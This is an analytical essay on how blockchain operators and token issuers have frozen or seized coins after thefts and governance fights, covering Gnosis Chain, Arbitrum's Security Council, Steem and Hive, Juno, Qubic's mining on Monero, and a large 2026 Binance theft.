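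On 12 December Philippe Schommers, Gnosis' head of infrastructure, announced that returning the coins would take a hard fork. The Defiant's *Gnosis Hard Fork to Recover Balancer Funds Sparks Debate on Immutability* gave the planned time as 16:11 UTC on 22 December. The fork went ahead that day and recovered about $9.4 million.

Operators had ten days to upgrade. Coinspeaker's *Gnosis Chain Warns of Validator Penalty Post Balancer Hack Recovery Hard Fork* (2025) reported that, a day after the fork, the project warned those who had not upgraded to do so to "avoid penalties". An operator who opposed the confiscation on principle would have incurred penalties unless many others had also refused. The number of upgrades is therefore no better a measure of consent than it was among Ethereum's miners in 2016.

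Gnosis Chain was not among the 166 chains that Bybit examined. Its validators froze and then took one party's coins in about seven weeks, which suggests that a chain's existing code does not reliably predict what its operators will do after a theft.

### Arbitrum: nine signatures and one transaction

Arbitrum is a layer-2 network, which means it processes transactions itself and regularly records them on Ethereum to use Ethereum's security. Some of its core contracts are on Ethereum, and in an emergency a twelve-person Security Council can replace them immediately if nine members agree.

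On 18 April 2026, attackers exploited the bridge of KelpDAO, a company whose token rsETH represents staked ether. The bridge relied on a single verifier. When the verifier approved a false message, the bridge released 116,500 unbacked rsETH, worth about $292 million. The attackers deposited them with lending applications, chiefly Aave, and borrowed ether against them. About 30,766 ether, worth $71 million, ended up at an address on Arbitrum.

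Steven Goldfeder, a co-founder of the company that develops Arbitrum, said the council had at first leaned towards leaving the coins alone, index.vn reported. Police gave the council information about the thief's identity, and its members checked that a seizure would affect no other user. Nine of the twelve members then voted to seize the coins, two days after the theft.

They used a contract called the Inbox, through which people on Ethereum send instructions to Arbitrum. The Inbox tells Arbitrum which address an instruction came from, and Arbitrum's nodes trust it. Arbitrum Security Council's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026) describes what happened next, all within a single Ethereum transaction:

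1. The council replaced the Inbox with a version that had one extra function, which could name any address as the sender.
2. It used this function to send an instruction that appeared to come from the thief, moving all the ether to an address that nobody holds a key for.
3. It put the original Inbox back.

If any step had failed, Ethereum would have cancelled all of them. The law firm Travers Smith notes in *DeFi exploits, on-chain interventions, and the private key* (2026) that Arbitrum did not stop or split. Node operators did not have to install anything and had no chance to refuse.

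Arbitrum differs from every other case so far in that its operators kept running the old software, which accepted the forged sender because it trusted a contract that nine people could change. On Ethereum, Sui and Gnosis Chain, operators had to adopt new software before coins could be taken without a signature. One forum member replied that the council could impersonate anyone on Arbitrum, and that nothing limited this power to recovering stolen coins. The council used the method again on 30 October 2026, after a theft from Binance, according to Basis Desk's *Arbitrum Council Freezes Binance Exploit Funds* (2026).

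### What became of the ether

Nine council members had taken the coins in one transaction, and the council had left the next decision to Arbitrum's token holders. On 25 April, Aave Labs, KelpDAO and colleagues (2026), in *[Constitutional] AIP*, asked the token holders to release the coins to a fund for people who had lost money in the theft. The normal procedure of discussion, votes and waiting periods would take about 49 days.

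Forum members mostly supported the idea but argued over who should be paid first. Some wanted Arbitrum's users to recover everything before anyone else received a share, since the coins had been found and frozen on Arbitrum. Others answered that the money had never belonged to Arbitrum, so its users had no special claim. Several also worried about being sued for voting. Aave Labs had promised to cover any legal costs of the council, the Arbitrum Foundation and the development company, without limit, but ordinary voters had no direct protection.

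Those worries proved reasonable on 1 May, when lawyers for families with unpaid court judgments against North Korea and Iran served Arbitrum with a restraining notice. The judgments against North Korea came to more than $877 million, according to Unchained. Investigators had publicly blamed the theft on the Lazarus Group, North Korea's hackers, so the lawyers argued that the ether was North Korean property and that the families could collect it.

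The families could not have made much use of that argument while the thief held the key. Once the council had moved the ether, a known group of people could release it, and a court could order them not to. The council froze the coins to help one set of victims, but the freeze also gave the families a way to pursue them.

The Block's *Arbitrum DAO approves $70 million ETH release for Kelp DAO recovery* (2026) reported on 8 May that token holders had approved the release in a preliminary vote, with 90.96% in favour. The same day, a New York judge allowed them to send the ether to Aave LLC on condition that the restraint still applied to it. Aave LLC promised not to sell or transfer the coins until the court agreed. The Defiant pointed out that the ruling dealt only with procedure and did not decide whether the families could collect. OneKey's *NY Judge Postpones Hearing on Aave’s Bid to Unlock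 $71M* (2026) gave 5 June as the date of the next hearing.

### Who may order a freeze?

EOS came closest to having a court. Its arbitration body, ECAF, gave each dispute a case number, appointed an arbitrator and issued written orders that applied "pending further review". But it could not enforce these orders, which worked only if all 21 producers obeyed and kept their files up to date. Arbitrum's council, by contrast, could enforce any decision at once but had no published test for when it should. Even forum users who praised the seizure asked what conditions justified one, who could request it, and how soon a vote had to follow.

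The evidence was fairly strong in all of these cases, because anyone could follow the stolen coins on the chain from the victim to the thief. Such evidence gets weaker with each further payment. VeChain's trackers automatically tagged every address that received coins from the thief. If operators had fed those tags straight into a freeze list, the thief could have gotten strangers' addresses frozen by sending them small amounts. Travers Smith warns that investigators may trace coins to an innocent person's address by mistake. That person might have a claim against whoever received the seized coins (possibly the original victim), and possibly against the people who approved the seizure.

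Outsiders have a harder time checking who controls an address. Arbitrum's council relied partly on what the police had told it about the thief, which users had to take on trust.

A wrongly frozen user has few ways to object. A blocked address cannot send transactions, so its owner cannot use it to pay for an on-chain hearing or vote in one. The owner can still prove control of the address by signing a message and publishing it elsewhere, but this only helps if someone is responsible for reading it. None of the votes on Sui, Gnosis Chain or Arbitrum gave the holder of the coins a formal right of reply.

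Operators can reverse a freeze, which is a good reason to separate it from confiscation. Sui's validators did this by freezing the coins within hours and voting on confiscation days later. Acting before a vote is easier to justify when the coins are about to leave than when they have not moved for months.

Courts may also compel people who hold such powers to use them. In 2023 the English High Court ordered the company behind Oasis, a lending application, to use a flaw in its program to recover coins from an earlier theft. In another English case, Tulip Trading, an owner of inaccessible bitcoins argued that Bitcoin's developers had a legal duty to help. The Court of Appeal decided only that the question deserved a trial, and Travers Smith, which acted in the case, expects the answer to depend on how much control the developers have. A council that can move any user's coins with nine signatures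 would find it much harder than Bitcoin's developers to argue that it cannot help.

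## What if the target has a say in the network? Steem, Hive and Juno

Anyone who buys enough coins or machines can gain influence over a permissionless network, so a target may hold some of the power that others want to use against it. The thieves on Sui, VeChain and Gnosis Chain had no part in deciding what happened to the stolen coins, but on Steem in 2020 the target was a businessman with almost a fifth of the coins. In principle, a target could also be an AI agent that had bought stake.

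### How Steem chose its block producers

Steem is a blockchain for social media, best known for the blogging site Steemit. Its coin holders elect the block producers, a method called delegated proof of stake. *Characterizing Coin-Based Voting Governance in DPoS Blockchains* (Li, Xu and Duan, 2023) explains that holders lock up coins to gain voting power, then vote for up to 30 candidates each. The winners take turns producing blocks. Steem has 20 leading producers, called witnesses, and a 21st seat. If 17 of the 21 agree, they can change the rules, block a user or reverse a transaction.

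Any five producers can therefore stop a change, but this gives a minority little protection on Steem, because a voter's full voting power counts for every candidate the voter supports. If two factions with 51 and 49 coins compete for 20 seats and each backs its own 20 candidates, the first faction's candidates get 51 votes each and the second's get 49, so the first faction wins all 20 seats.

On TRON, a rival chain, voters must divide their voting power among their candidates. The smaller faction could then put 4.9 votes behind each of ten candidates, and the larger faction could win at most ten seats however it divided its 51 votes.

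Li and colleagues reconstructed the elections on Steem, TRON and EOS for each day from August 2018 to July 2020. They removed one voter's votes at a time and counted how many seats would have gone to different candidates. Before February 2020, no single voter on any of the three chains decided more than about a fifth of the seats, but in March 2020 one voter decided nearly all of the seats on Steem.

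They also found that holders had locked up only about half of Steem's coins. Only locked coins counted in votes, but anyone who acquired the rest could lock them up and change the result.

### How Justin Sun lost his votes and won them back

On 14 February 2020, Steemit's chairman announced that he had sold the company, which owned about 65 million STEEM, to Justin Sun, the founder of TRON. *SoK* (2024), a survey of attacks on governance votes, puts Sun's share at 30% of all STEEM. That seems too high, because Steem's witnesses later wrote that 83.2 million STEEM was about 23% of the supply, which would make 65 million about 18%.

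One user told The Block that the company's coins were "essentially premined", meaning the company had acquired them before most people could take part. The user added that the company had always said the coins were for attracting users and building the community. The witnesses feared that Sun would use the coins to take control. On 22 or 24 February (accounts differ), before he had used them against anyone, the witnesses installed a soft fork that stopped the company's accounts from voting or moving their coins.

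The Block's *Tron takeover?* describes what happened on 2 March:

1. The exchanges Binance, Huobi and Poloniex locked up more than 42 million STEEM, including coins that customers had deposited with them. The freeze did not cover these coins, so they could vote.
2. The Steemit team used an account called dev365 to direct votes to its own candidates, who took all of the top 20 places.
3. A hard fork removed the freeze, and Sun's 65 million coins could vote again.

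Li and colleagues write that the takeover took less than an hour. The share of coins locked up for voting rose from about 50 to 65% that month. The exchanges' 42 million coins were roughly 12% of the supply, so they could account for most of that rise, though the witnesses' supporters may have locked up more coins too.

The freeze failed because it depended on the witnesses who enforced it keeping their seats. They had disabled the largest known block of votes against them, but they had no control over coins that had never voted. Three companies could vote enough of those coins to unseat them without asking the coins' owners.

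Sun called the witnesses "malicious hackers" who had frozen more than $10 million of legally owned property. Binance's Changpeng Zhao said he had approved what he thought was a routine upgrade, and Huobi said Sun's side had told it that Steem was about to be attacked. Both denied taking payment. Buterin nevertheless called the takeover a "de facto bribe attack", because exchanges offer customers convenience and get to use the customers' votes in return.

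The exchanges had also put their customers' access to the coins at risk, because locked STEEM normally took 13 weeks to withdraw. Steemit's team proposed an emergency hard fork to cut this to between one and three days. After a public outcry, Binance and Huobi withdrew their votes, according to The Block's *Justin Sun stands by TRON's decision to overturn community governance rule* (2020). Poloniex had made no statement.

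Their withdrawal did not restore the old witnesses, because Sun could now use the company's own stake and another account had begun supporting his candidates. Sun and Steemit had promised to hand control back once the danger was over, which the team expected to take four to six weeks. But Li and colleagues found that a single voter dominated nearly the whole committee for months.

Steem had only about 20 leading producers, and they acted quickly, which fits the view that only small groups can intervene. But voters could also replace them quickly. On a chain that elects its producers, the number of large voters may matter more than the number of producers.

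### The opponents leave for Hive

Sun's opponents could not win an election on Steem, so they copied the chain. The Block's *Steem community plans hard fork to expel Justin Sun's Steemit* (2020) reported that the new network, Hive, would start on 20 March as a direct copy of Steem with a few small upgrades. Blocktrades, a leading witness, argued that Steemit had lost almost all its value since Sun bought it because all its developers had resigned.

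A complete copy would have given Sun the same votes on Hive, so Hive's organisers copied the accounts but moved certain holders' new coins into a communal fund. In the *Steem Consensus Witness Statement*, published two months later, Steem's new witnesses counted 326 affected accounts holding 83.2 million coins. If the company still had about 65 million, some 18 million belonged to other people. According to CoinDesk's *Steem Hard Fork Confiscates $6.3M, Community Immediately Takes It Back* (2020), those people included some of the witnesses then in office on Steem.

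Hive's supporters answered that they had taken nothing, since no HIVE had existed before the split. The new witnesses replied that Hive's own records showed coins leaving the 326 accounts. That reply relies too much on how the exclusion was carried out, because the organisers could have reached the same result without a transfer by leaving those balances out of the copy. It seems fairer to say that the excluded holders kept everything they had owned but did not get what every other holder received. Hive's organisers also had an interest in the decision. The new witnesses complained that a small group in effect controlled the fund that received the coins.

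### Steem turns the same tools on its opponents

Most of the people who left for Hive still had coins on Steem, which Sun's side now controlled. By 5 April, Steem's witnesses had frozen eight Hive-linked accounts holding 17.6 million STEEM, worth about $3.2 million, according to Cryptonewz's *Steem Witnesses Freeze $3.2M in Latest Tit-for-Tat With Hard Fork Insurgents* (2020).

The new witnesses insisted that this freeze was fairer than the one in February because they had announced it in advance and were responding to an actual event, the Hive split, whereas the old witnesses had acted on a guess about what Sun might do. The second point is reasonable. Freezing coins because of how their owner might vote penalizes someone who hasn't done anything, and a rule that allowed it would put any large holder at risk. But the old witnesses could not have waited for proof, because once Sun had used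 his votes against them, they would have lost the power to respond.

The announcement did not help the affected users much, because someone who began withdrawing locked coins on the day of the split would normally have needed until mid-June to get them all out. On 20 May, Steem's witnesses carried out a hard fork that seized the coins of 64 accounts. In a letter, lawyers for some of the owners put the total at 23.6 million STEEM, worth about $6.3 million. One owner, Dan Hensley, told CoinDesk he was losing around $1 million.

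The witnesses accused the 64 of contributing to threats against the chain or to the theft of STEEM holders' assets. Their wider list of complaints included deliberately destabilising the network, posting spam, collecting rewards for recycled articles and spreading rumours. A user commenting on the statement pointed out that everyone received the same penalty, although the alleged offences varied in severity. The witnesses said holders could propose changes to the list afterwards through Steem's own funding system. Votes in that system are weighted by coins held, so owners who had just lost their coins would have had to persuade other holders to support them.

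Sun denied involvement. Hensley claimed that every human witness had resigned and that Sun had replaced them with puppets. The lawyers' letter called the fork a "planned theft" and warned exchanges that they might become accessories by supporting it.

The software sent the coins to a new account called community321, whose owner nobody had identified. CoinDesk reported that somebody apparently moved them to the exchange Bittrex soon afterwards to try to return them to their owners. The witnesses promised to recover the coins. They had used their software to take the coins without their owners' signatures, but they could no longer use it to decide who got the coins once Bittrex held them.

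### Juno: a large holder who lost the vote

The opposite happened two years later on Juno, a chain in the Cosmos family, where users outvoted a large holder and took the holder's coins. At its launch in October 2021, Juno gave free coins to people who had staked ATOM on Cosmos Hub. To keep power from concentrating, its founders capped each recipient at 50,000 JUNO and excluded exchanges. Users then noticed that someone had combined the free coins from several wallets into one, which eventually held about 3 million JUNO.

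In March 2022, Juno's Proposal 16 called for cutting a large holder's balance to 50,000 JUNO. Blockworks valued the holder's coins at about $122 million and reported fears that selling them all at once could wipe out the market for JUNO on decentralised exchanges. Voters also worried about the holder's influence over future votes.

The holder, a Japanese business called CCN, then explained that it managed money for clients. According to Blockworks' *Juno's DAO Votes To Confiscate $35M in Tokens From Whale*, users came to accept that CCN had not cheated, but decided it had never been eligible because it was a kind of exchange. The remedy stayed much the same even though users had dropped the original accusation, which suggests that the size of the holding mattered more than how CCN had acquired it.

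CCN could vote and make proposals like anyone else. It offered to split the coins equally with the community and voted for its own offer, which failed. It then proposed that an independent auditor check its clients' identities so that each could receive a share, but only 3.6% of the vote supported this. If CCN was telling the truth, the voters were about to take coins from clients who had done nothing wrong, and who were exposed because CCN held all their coins in one place. Customers' coins had also played a part on Steem, where exchanges used them to win a vote.

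Juno's *Unity Proposal* (2022) passed on 29 April with 71.23% in favour (about 20.9 million coins) and 17.43% against (about 5.1 million), on a turnout of 91.05%. Opponents would have needed another 15.8 million votes to draw level, roughly five times what CCN owned. CCN had about a tenth of the votes cast, and almost everyone else was already voting, so unlike Sun on Steem, it had no large reserve of idle coins to call on.

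The proposal set an upgrade for 4 May that would cancel CCN's stake, skip the usual 28-day wait for withdrawing it and send the whole balance to a contract that the community controlled. More than a month passed between Proposal 16 and the upgrade, so CCN could have waited out the 28 days, withdrawn the coins and sold them. The confiscation worked partly because CCN stayed to argue its case, which a thief probably would not have done.

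Crypto News Australia's *Typo Sees $36 Million in Seized Whale JUNO Tokens* reports that the seized coins went to an address nobody could use, because someone had pasted a transaction's identifying code into the software where the contract's address belonged. More than 120 validators ran the upgrade, and none of them noticed. The coins' owner, who might have checked the destination before signing an ordinary payment, had no say in the transfer. Moving the coins again required a second upgrade, which 97.55% of the vote supported, according to Safeheron's *Juno Unexpectedly Transferred $36 Million in Cryptocurrency to Wrong Wallet Address*.

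### Monero: an opponent with machines instead of coins

On a proof-of-work chain, influence comes from computing power, so freezing an account can't remove it. In August 2025, Qubic, a blockchain project that pays people for the use of their computers, had many of those computers mine Monero, a currency designed for privacy. It sold the mined coins and used the proceeds to support the price of its own token and pay its miners bonuses. It announced that it had taken control of 51% of Monero's computing power.

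The announcement overstated Qubic's power. *Inside Qubic's Selfish Mining Campaign on Monero* (Lee and Kim, 2025) attributes 23.38% of the blocks observed between August and mid-October to Qubic. Its share approached or briefly passed 50% in some hours but never reached 51% over a full day.

Qubic still caused disruption by selfish mining, which means keeping new blocks secret for a while. If Qubic secretly finds two blocks while the other miners find one, it can publish both. Nodes then switch to its longer chain and discard the other miners' block, wasting their work. Qubic risks wasting its own blocks if the others catch up before it publishes.

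Whether this pays depends on the miner's share of computing power, α, and on how often other miners build on its block when two blocks compete at the same height. Lee and Kim found that they almost never chose Qubic's. In that case, the standard model gives a selfish miner this share of the accepted blocks:

R = [4α²(1 − α)² − α³] / [1 − α(1 + (2 − α)α)]

An honest miner would expect a share of α. Selfish mining earns more than that only when α is above one third. During its most active periods, Qubic had 28.33% of the hash rate, for which the formula gives 24.56% of blocks. It got 25.75%, more than the formula gives but less than honest mining would be expected to earn. Over those periods and the gaps between them, it earned 11,045 blocks, 4% fewer than the 11,505 expected from honest mining.

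Other miners had about three quarters of the computing power, enough to reject all of Qubic's blocks if they could recognise them and agree to do so. Monero blocks do not record who mined them. Lee and Kim found a pattern in a field of Qubic's blocks that identified 13,000 of them, and separate data confirmed 99.92% of these. But miners fill in that field themselves, so Qubic could have changed the pattern as soon as anyone used it for a blacklist.

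Volunteers tried to expose the hidden blocks instead. They connected to Qubic's network and matched the tasks it sent out with the answers that came back to rebuild complete blocks, then broadcast them before Qubic was ready to. Qubic encrypted its messages, but the volunteers reported recovering the key. Qubic then changed its encryption several times and finally left some transactions out of the tasks, so that nobody could rebuild a block in time. Lee and Kim could not establish whether the volunteers had affected Qubic's earnings.

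Monero's developers and users also discussed changing the rules. One proposal, Publish or Perish, would give less weight to blocks that arrive late. Another would have honest pools mine on top of Qubic's hidden blocks when they could detect them. Catenaa's *Monero's 51% Attack, Community Considers Consensus Overhaul* (2025) lists more ambitious plans, such as sharing mining with Bitcoin or having a randomly chosen group of nodes lock in each block.

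The measure closest to deployment was a set of checkpoints. Monero's core team would regularly publish the identity of a recent block through the domain name system, and participating mining pools would reject any chain without that block. If the team had confirmed block 108, for example, Qubic could not have replaced it with a hidden chain that branched off at block 100, however long that chain was. Qubic could still have mined, but it could no longer have undone older blocks.

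The checkpoint code had been in Monero's software since 2014, but nobody had used it this way on the live network. The call for comments, *Monero community input needed*, listed objections to the plan. Most large honest pools would have to switch the checkpoints on voluntarily, and nodes would stop following the chain with the most work. The call also compared the plan to a majority of miners colluding against a minority, and cited two earlier security failures, in 2019 and 2023, as reasons for care over who controlled the records.

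Lee and Kim describe the volunteers' efforts but no coordinated change to Monero's protocol. Exchanges took their own precautions against Qubic. Kraken suspended deposits and later accepted them only after 720 further blocks, so honest customers had to wait about a day at Monero's normal pace.

Qubic left Monero voluntarily. On 23 April 2026 it announced that it had moved all its mining to Dogecoin and would use its ordinary processors to train AI, according to MetaTrader's *Qubic Launches Dogecoin Mining Phase 3* (2026). Monero's users had tolerated it for more than eight months. The objections to checkpoints suggest that some of this restraint came from principle, but Qubic was also earning less than it would have from honest mining, and removing it may never have seemed urgent enough.

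### What the target keeps when everyone else leaves

Hive's organisers found a way to exclude someone they could not outvote, because copying a chain does not require the permission of whoever controls the original. As in any split, the cost to the target depends on how many people follow. Suppose all the coins on a chain are worth V before a split, and a fraction f of that value moves to the new chain. A holder with a share w of the coins then has:

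- w × V in total, if the new chain includes them
- w × (1 − f) × V, if it leaves them out

If Sun's coins were worth $13 million and 40% of the value moved to Hive, he would have lost $5.2 million and kept $7.8 million. If nobody had valued the new coin, he would have lost nothing. The formula is exact only if the split itself leaves the total value unchanged, which is unlikely.

The old coin did not collapse in Sun's case. His own valuation in early March implied at least 15 cents per STEEM. Judging by the values people gave for the frozen and seized coins, the price was about 18 cents in early April and between 20 and 27 cents on 20 May. Many things move a coin's price, so this doesn't prove the split was harmless to Sun. But he still had a working chain and coins that people would buy, much as The DAO's thief did on Ethereum Classic.

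Leaving also strengthened Sun's position on Steem, since opponents who move to another chain have less reason to vote on the old one. Any coins they leave behind are vulnerable to the person they were trying to escape, as the 64 owners discovered. People who plan to exclude a powerful holder this way would be safer selling their old coins first, though a long withdrawal period may prevent this and heavy selling would lower the price.

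Copying a chain to exclude an attacker works better when the attacker's power comes from coins than when it comes from mining computers. Monero's users could have started a new chain without Qubic's coins, but Qubic's computers could have begun mining it the same day unless it also changed its mining algorithm.

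## What if the target can move? The Binance theft of October 2026

The operators of a blockchain can act only on coins on their own chain. On Sui and Cronos, the thieves kept what they had moved to other chains before the validators reacted. Operators have to catch a target before it leaves, or hope that the next chain's operators will act too.

On 29 October 2026, a thief took about $6.3 billion from the exchange Binance, the largest cryptocurrency theft on record. Reuters' *Blockchain analysis firm TRM says N. Korea behind $6.3 bil. Binance crypto* (2026) quotes TRM Labs as saying that the coins left on ten blockchains, most within about 20 minutes. Some were dollar tokens that a company could freeze, and some were on a network with an emergency council. Much of the rest was bitcoin and ether, which have no issuer. Many groups with very different powers therefore had to respond to the same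 thief on the same evening.

### The first four hours

Binance kept coins for everyday withdrawals in hot wallets, whose keys are on machines connected to the internet. According to *Binance’s $6.4 billion hack* (crypto research regulation lab, 2026), the thief probably got into the system that signed payments from those wallets. The transfers carried valid signatures, so the networks accepted them, as Ethereum had accepted the payment out of Bybit.

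On Ethereum the thief used EIP-7702, a feature that lets the holder of an ordinary address attach a program to it. The thief attached one to a Binance wallet and used it to send the wallet's contents to the thief's own addresses. The program stayed attached for hours, which let the thief collect new deposits six more times.

Novaknown's *Binance's $6.36bn Hack* (2026) relays TRM's record of the freezes. The table counts minutes from the main sweep of the Ethereum wallet.

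| Time (UTC) | Minutes | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 20:05 | −19 | Coins start leaving Binance |
| 20:24 | 0 | Main sweep |
| 21:01 | 37 | Tether freezes 971.1 million USDT in the main receiving wallet |
| 21:04 | 40 | Circle freezes 823 million USDC |
| 22:01 | 97 | Ripple freezes 40.5 million of its dollar token, RLUSD |
| 22:10 | 106 | World Liberty Financial, a company linked to President Trump's family, freezes 27.8 million of its token, USD1 |
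| 23:56 | 212 | The thief's last known sweep of new deposits |
| 00:08 | 224 | Arbitrum's Security Council seizes about $30 million |

Chainalysis' *The $6.4 Billion Binance Exploit* (2026) reports that the freezes had started by 21:14 UTC, which is consistent with TRM's time for Tether.

Each issuer acted separately, and the slower ones saved less. Circle froze its 823 million tokens before the thief had converted any of them. Ripple took almost an hour longer, and by then the thief had sold 48 million RLUSD, more than Ripple then froze. Ripple could not freeze the 233 million XRP, worth about $296 million, that the thief had taken in the first four minutes. Unlike RLUSD, XRP is the native coin of its own chain, and Ripple cannot block it despite being closely associated with it.

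### Why the totals differ

TRM Labs' *North Korea Steals USD 6.36 Billion From Binance in the Largest Hack* puts the theft at $6.36 billion, and Chainalysis puts it at about $6.4 billion. Radar Digital's *Binance hack* (2026) reports estimates of $6.43 billion from Elliptic, a third tracing firm, and $6.34 billion from Binance itself, and attributes the differences to valuation methods. EconoTimes' *TRM Labs Links $6.3 Billion Binance Theft to North Korea-Linked Hackers* (2026) reports that TRM also valued the same coins at $6.23 billion, using prices at the time it published its findings. That price change alone exceeds the gap between the four estimates, so Radar Digital's explanation is plausible. Chainalysis also gave a lower estimate of $5.912 billion, which may have been an early count.

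The totals for frozen coins differ mainly because people counted at different times. Binance reported $2.54 billion at 23:35 UTC, and TRM counted $2.7 billion about an hour later. Chainalysis put the total at about $2.8 billion, and Elliptic put it at $2.85 billion.

TRM listed freezes totaling about $2.69 billion, 99% of it frozen by issuers of dollar tokens. The thief still had about $2.4 billion in bitcoin and ether. The other $1.3 billion or so was mostly in coins such as XRP and Solana's SOL, or in tokens that the thief had sold or deposited before a freeze.

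Investigators blamed the same North Korean group, TraderTraitor, for the Binance theft and the 2025 Bybit theft, though North Korea denied involvement in the Binance theft. Novaknown calculates that about 42% of the value stolen from Binance was frozen, compared with about 3% in the weeks after the Bybit theft. It argues that the response had not improved much and that the thief had taken more coins with an issuer this time, since the Bybit coins were almost all ether. The 99% share supports that argument, because the people who run whole networks contributed almost nothing to the amount frozen.

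A freeze does not return anything to the victim. Associated Press' *FBI says US has seized $1.2 billion worth of cryptocurrency stolen* (2026) reported on 12 November that the Justice Department had court authorization to seize or restrain more than $1.2 billion of the frozen coins. The government would normally file for forfeiture next, and a judge would decide who had a legitimate claim. After the KelpDAO theft in April, families with unpaid judgments against North Korea joined the dispute over who had such a claim.

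### The price of escape

Chainalysis describes the first hour as a race. The thief moved about $500 million of dollar tokens into one wallet to swap them for coins that nobody could freeze. In nearly 20 minutes, the thief swapped $325 million of them for ether worth $285 million. Ten minutes later, the thief sent the remaining $175 million to other wallets, where the issuers froze it.

The loss on the swap was:

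(325 − 285) / 325 ≈ 12.3%

The thief received about 122,300 ether, which works out at roughly $2,660 each when the market price was about $2,330.

Whether this was a bad bargain depends on q, the chance that the issuer freezes the tokens before the thief can use them. Keeping $100 of tokens yields $100 × (1 − q) on average, while selling them at this discount yields $87.70 for certain, so selling is better whenever q is above 12.3%. Someone who had just carried out the largest theft on record would surely have put q far higher, and might have accepted a much worse price.

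Lack of time seems to have limited the thief more than the cost did. The thief was selling about $16 million of tokens a minute, and at that pace would have needed about an hour to sell the 971.1 million USDT in the main wallet. If Tether had been as slow as Ripple, the thief would have had that hour, although such heavy selling would have worsened the price.

As crypto research regulation lab points out, the 12% reflects the thief's hurry, the size of the trade and the risk of dealing with an unknown seller, as well as the cost of avoiding a freeze. Anyone buying 122,300 ether in 20 minutes, about 100 a second, would push the price up, even with legitimate money. The traders who sold the ether also risked holding tokens that Tether might later freeze, or having to explain to the police why they had bought them.

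The size of the trade probably contributed more to the discount than any fee for handling stolen money. Novaknown cites an analysis by the data firm Bitquery that put the thief's total loss from bad prices at about $119 million, which must include other trades. Arbitrage traders and bots, who profit from price gaps between markets, took $59.9 million of it. People who had supplied coins to trading pools earned $20.2 million. The professional traders who filled the thief's orders kept only about $6.7 million. They would presumably have kept more if the discount had mainly been a charge for accepting stolen tokens.

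Another $29.5 million went to Ethereum's validators and to block builders, the specialised firms that assemble blocks for them. Both could in principle have left out the thief's trades. But a validator who did so would have given up a share of the money, and the next validator could have included the same trade a few seconds later.

Swapping dollar tokens for ether also exposed the thief to changes in ether's price. Elliptic's figures for mid-November imply a price of about $1,760. At that price, the 122,300 ether was worth about $215 million, a third less than the tokens the thief had paid for it.

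The thief paid 12% to leave in a great hurry with a very large sum. A target with more time would pay far less. Someone who exchanged a few thousand dollars a day would hardly move the market, and someone who had always asked for payment in ether would have nothing to convert.

### Leaving the collateral behind

The thief also moved funds through lending programs. One wallet deposited 60 million USDT with Aave as security and borrowed about 19,760 ether, worth around $46 million. If the thief never repaid the loan, they would give up $60 million of tokens for $46 million of ether, a loss of 23%. But borrowing avoided selling into a falling price, and the deposited tokens were no longer at the thief's address when the issuer came to freeze it.

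Once the stolen tokens are in a lending pool, it is much harder to freeze them without freezing other people's tokens too. Suppose a pool holds 300 million tokens from honest depositors and 60 million from a thief. The issuer can block the pool's address, but that would also lock up the honest depositors' 300 million. The issuer could instead wait for the thief to withdraw, but a thief who has already borrowed against the deposit may never do so.

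The thief put 300 million USDT into JustLend, a lending program on the chain Tron. EconoTimes' *Chainalysis Tracks Binance Theft Funds Through Tron DeFi* (2026) reports that thieves had also swapped Tron's own coin for dollar tokens and deposited those in lending programs. The swap replaced a coin that has no issuer with tokens that an issuer could freeze, but the thieves may have expected the issuer to hesitate before freezing a pool full of other people's money.

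Aave responded by restricting new deposits and loans, which stopped the thief from borrowing more but also kept ordinary users from borrowing. Binance's own customers fared worse. The exchange halted withdrawals, and customers who had traded with borrowed money could not add funds to protect their positions, so some lost those positions while their money was stuck.

### What the networks did

| Layer | Who had to agree | First action after the main sweep | What it reached |
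|---|---|---|---|
| Token issuers | One company for each token | 37 minutes | About $2.66 billion |
| Arbitrum | Nine of twelve council members | 3 hours 44 minutes | About $30 million |
| Polygon | Block producers for the freeze, most operators for the recovery | Recovery planned for six weeks later | At most about $5 million |
| Ethereum and Bitcoin | More than half of stake or computing power | None | None of about $2.4 billion |

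The amounts in the table fall sharply as the number of people who must agree rises. This fits the view that only small groups can act, but the table exaggerates the effect because the thief happened to hold very different sums on each network. Arbitrum's council, for example, could not have seized $2 billion because the thief did not hold that much on Arbitrum.

The council took 8,426 ether and 74.6 million ARB, the token whose holders vote on Arbitrum's affairs. It acted in less than four hours, compared with two days after the KelpDAO theft in April. Its members had less to decide this time because they already had a working method and a recent precedent. Neutralists had predicted that one exception would make the next one easier, and on Arbitrum it apparently did. But both targets were thieves whom investigators linked to North Korea, so the council had not yet used its power against a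 different kind of user.

The council also deprived the thief of 74.6 million votes by taking the ARB. The seized coins can move only if Arbitrum's token holders approve, and the thief could have voted against moving them. Radar Digital reported on 22 November that the coins were still locked. SomaXBT, an independent investigator, had counted about $32 million as recovered, probably the same coins, but Binance had not confirmed receiving anything.

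TRM's list of freezes at 00:30 UTC named four companies and one council, but no validators. Solana's validators were not on it, though the thief still had 970,500 SOL there, and neither were BNB Chain's, who had halted their chain in 2022 over a much smaller theft. A halt would have been a poor remedy for a theft spread over ten chains, because it would have stopped every honest user of one chain to freeze a small part of the money while the thief kept using the other nine.

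### Polygon's Salvador fork

Polygon is a low-fee chain closely related to Ethereum. Its block producers have blocked five addresses that hold 70.49 million POL, the chain's own coin, worth about $5.3 million at late-November prices. One address is connected to the Binance theft, and the other four to security incidents at Polymarket, a betting market that runs on Polygon.

To recover the coins without the holders' signatures, Polygon Labs, the company that develops the chain, plans a hard fork called Salvador. EconoTimes' *Polygon Sets Dec. 3 Salvador Test Ahead of Targeted POL Recovery Rollout* (2026) describes how it would work:

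1. Nodes reject every transaction signed with the five old keys, along with any EIP-7702 authorization that relies on them.
2. After the block at which the fork takes effect, the software installs a program called Sweeper at each of the five addresses. No coins move yet.
3. Anyone can then start a Sweeper. It sends the POL to a recovery address that the developers have fixed in advance, one for the four Polymarket addresses and another for the Binance address.

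The ban on authorizations is needed because EIP-7702 lets the holder of a key sign a permission that another account can submit. If nodes rejected only transactions from the five addresses, the thief could use a new account to try to attach a rival program to one of them.

The plan resembles the theft. The thief attached a program to Binance's wallet that emptied it, and Polygon's operators would attach their own program, Sweeper, to the thief's wallet. Binance's key had authorized the thief's program, whereas Sweeper would work only because Polygon's operators had agreed to install it.

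Salvador separates the rule change from the movement of coins, whereas Ethereum's 2016 fork moved the ether as it took effect. On Polygon, anyone could inspect the installed Sweeper before someone started it, and whoever started it could not divert the money. But a mistake in the fixed address, like the one in Juno's upgrade, would be hard to correct. A rehearsal on a test network would catch such a mistake only if it used the same recovery addresses as the real fork.

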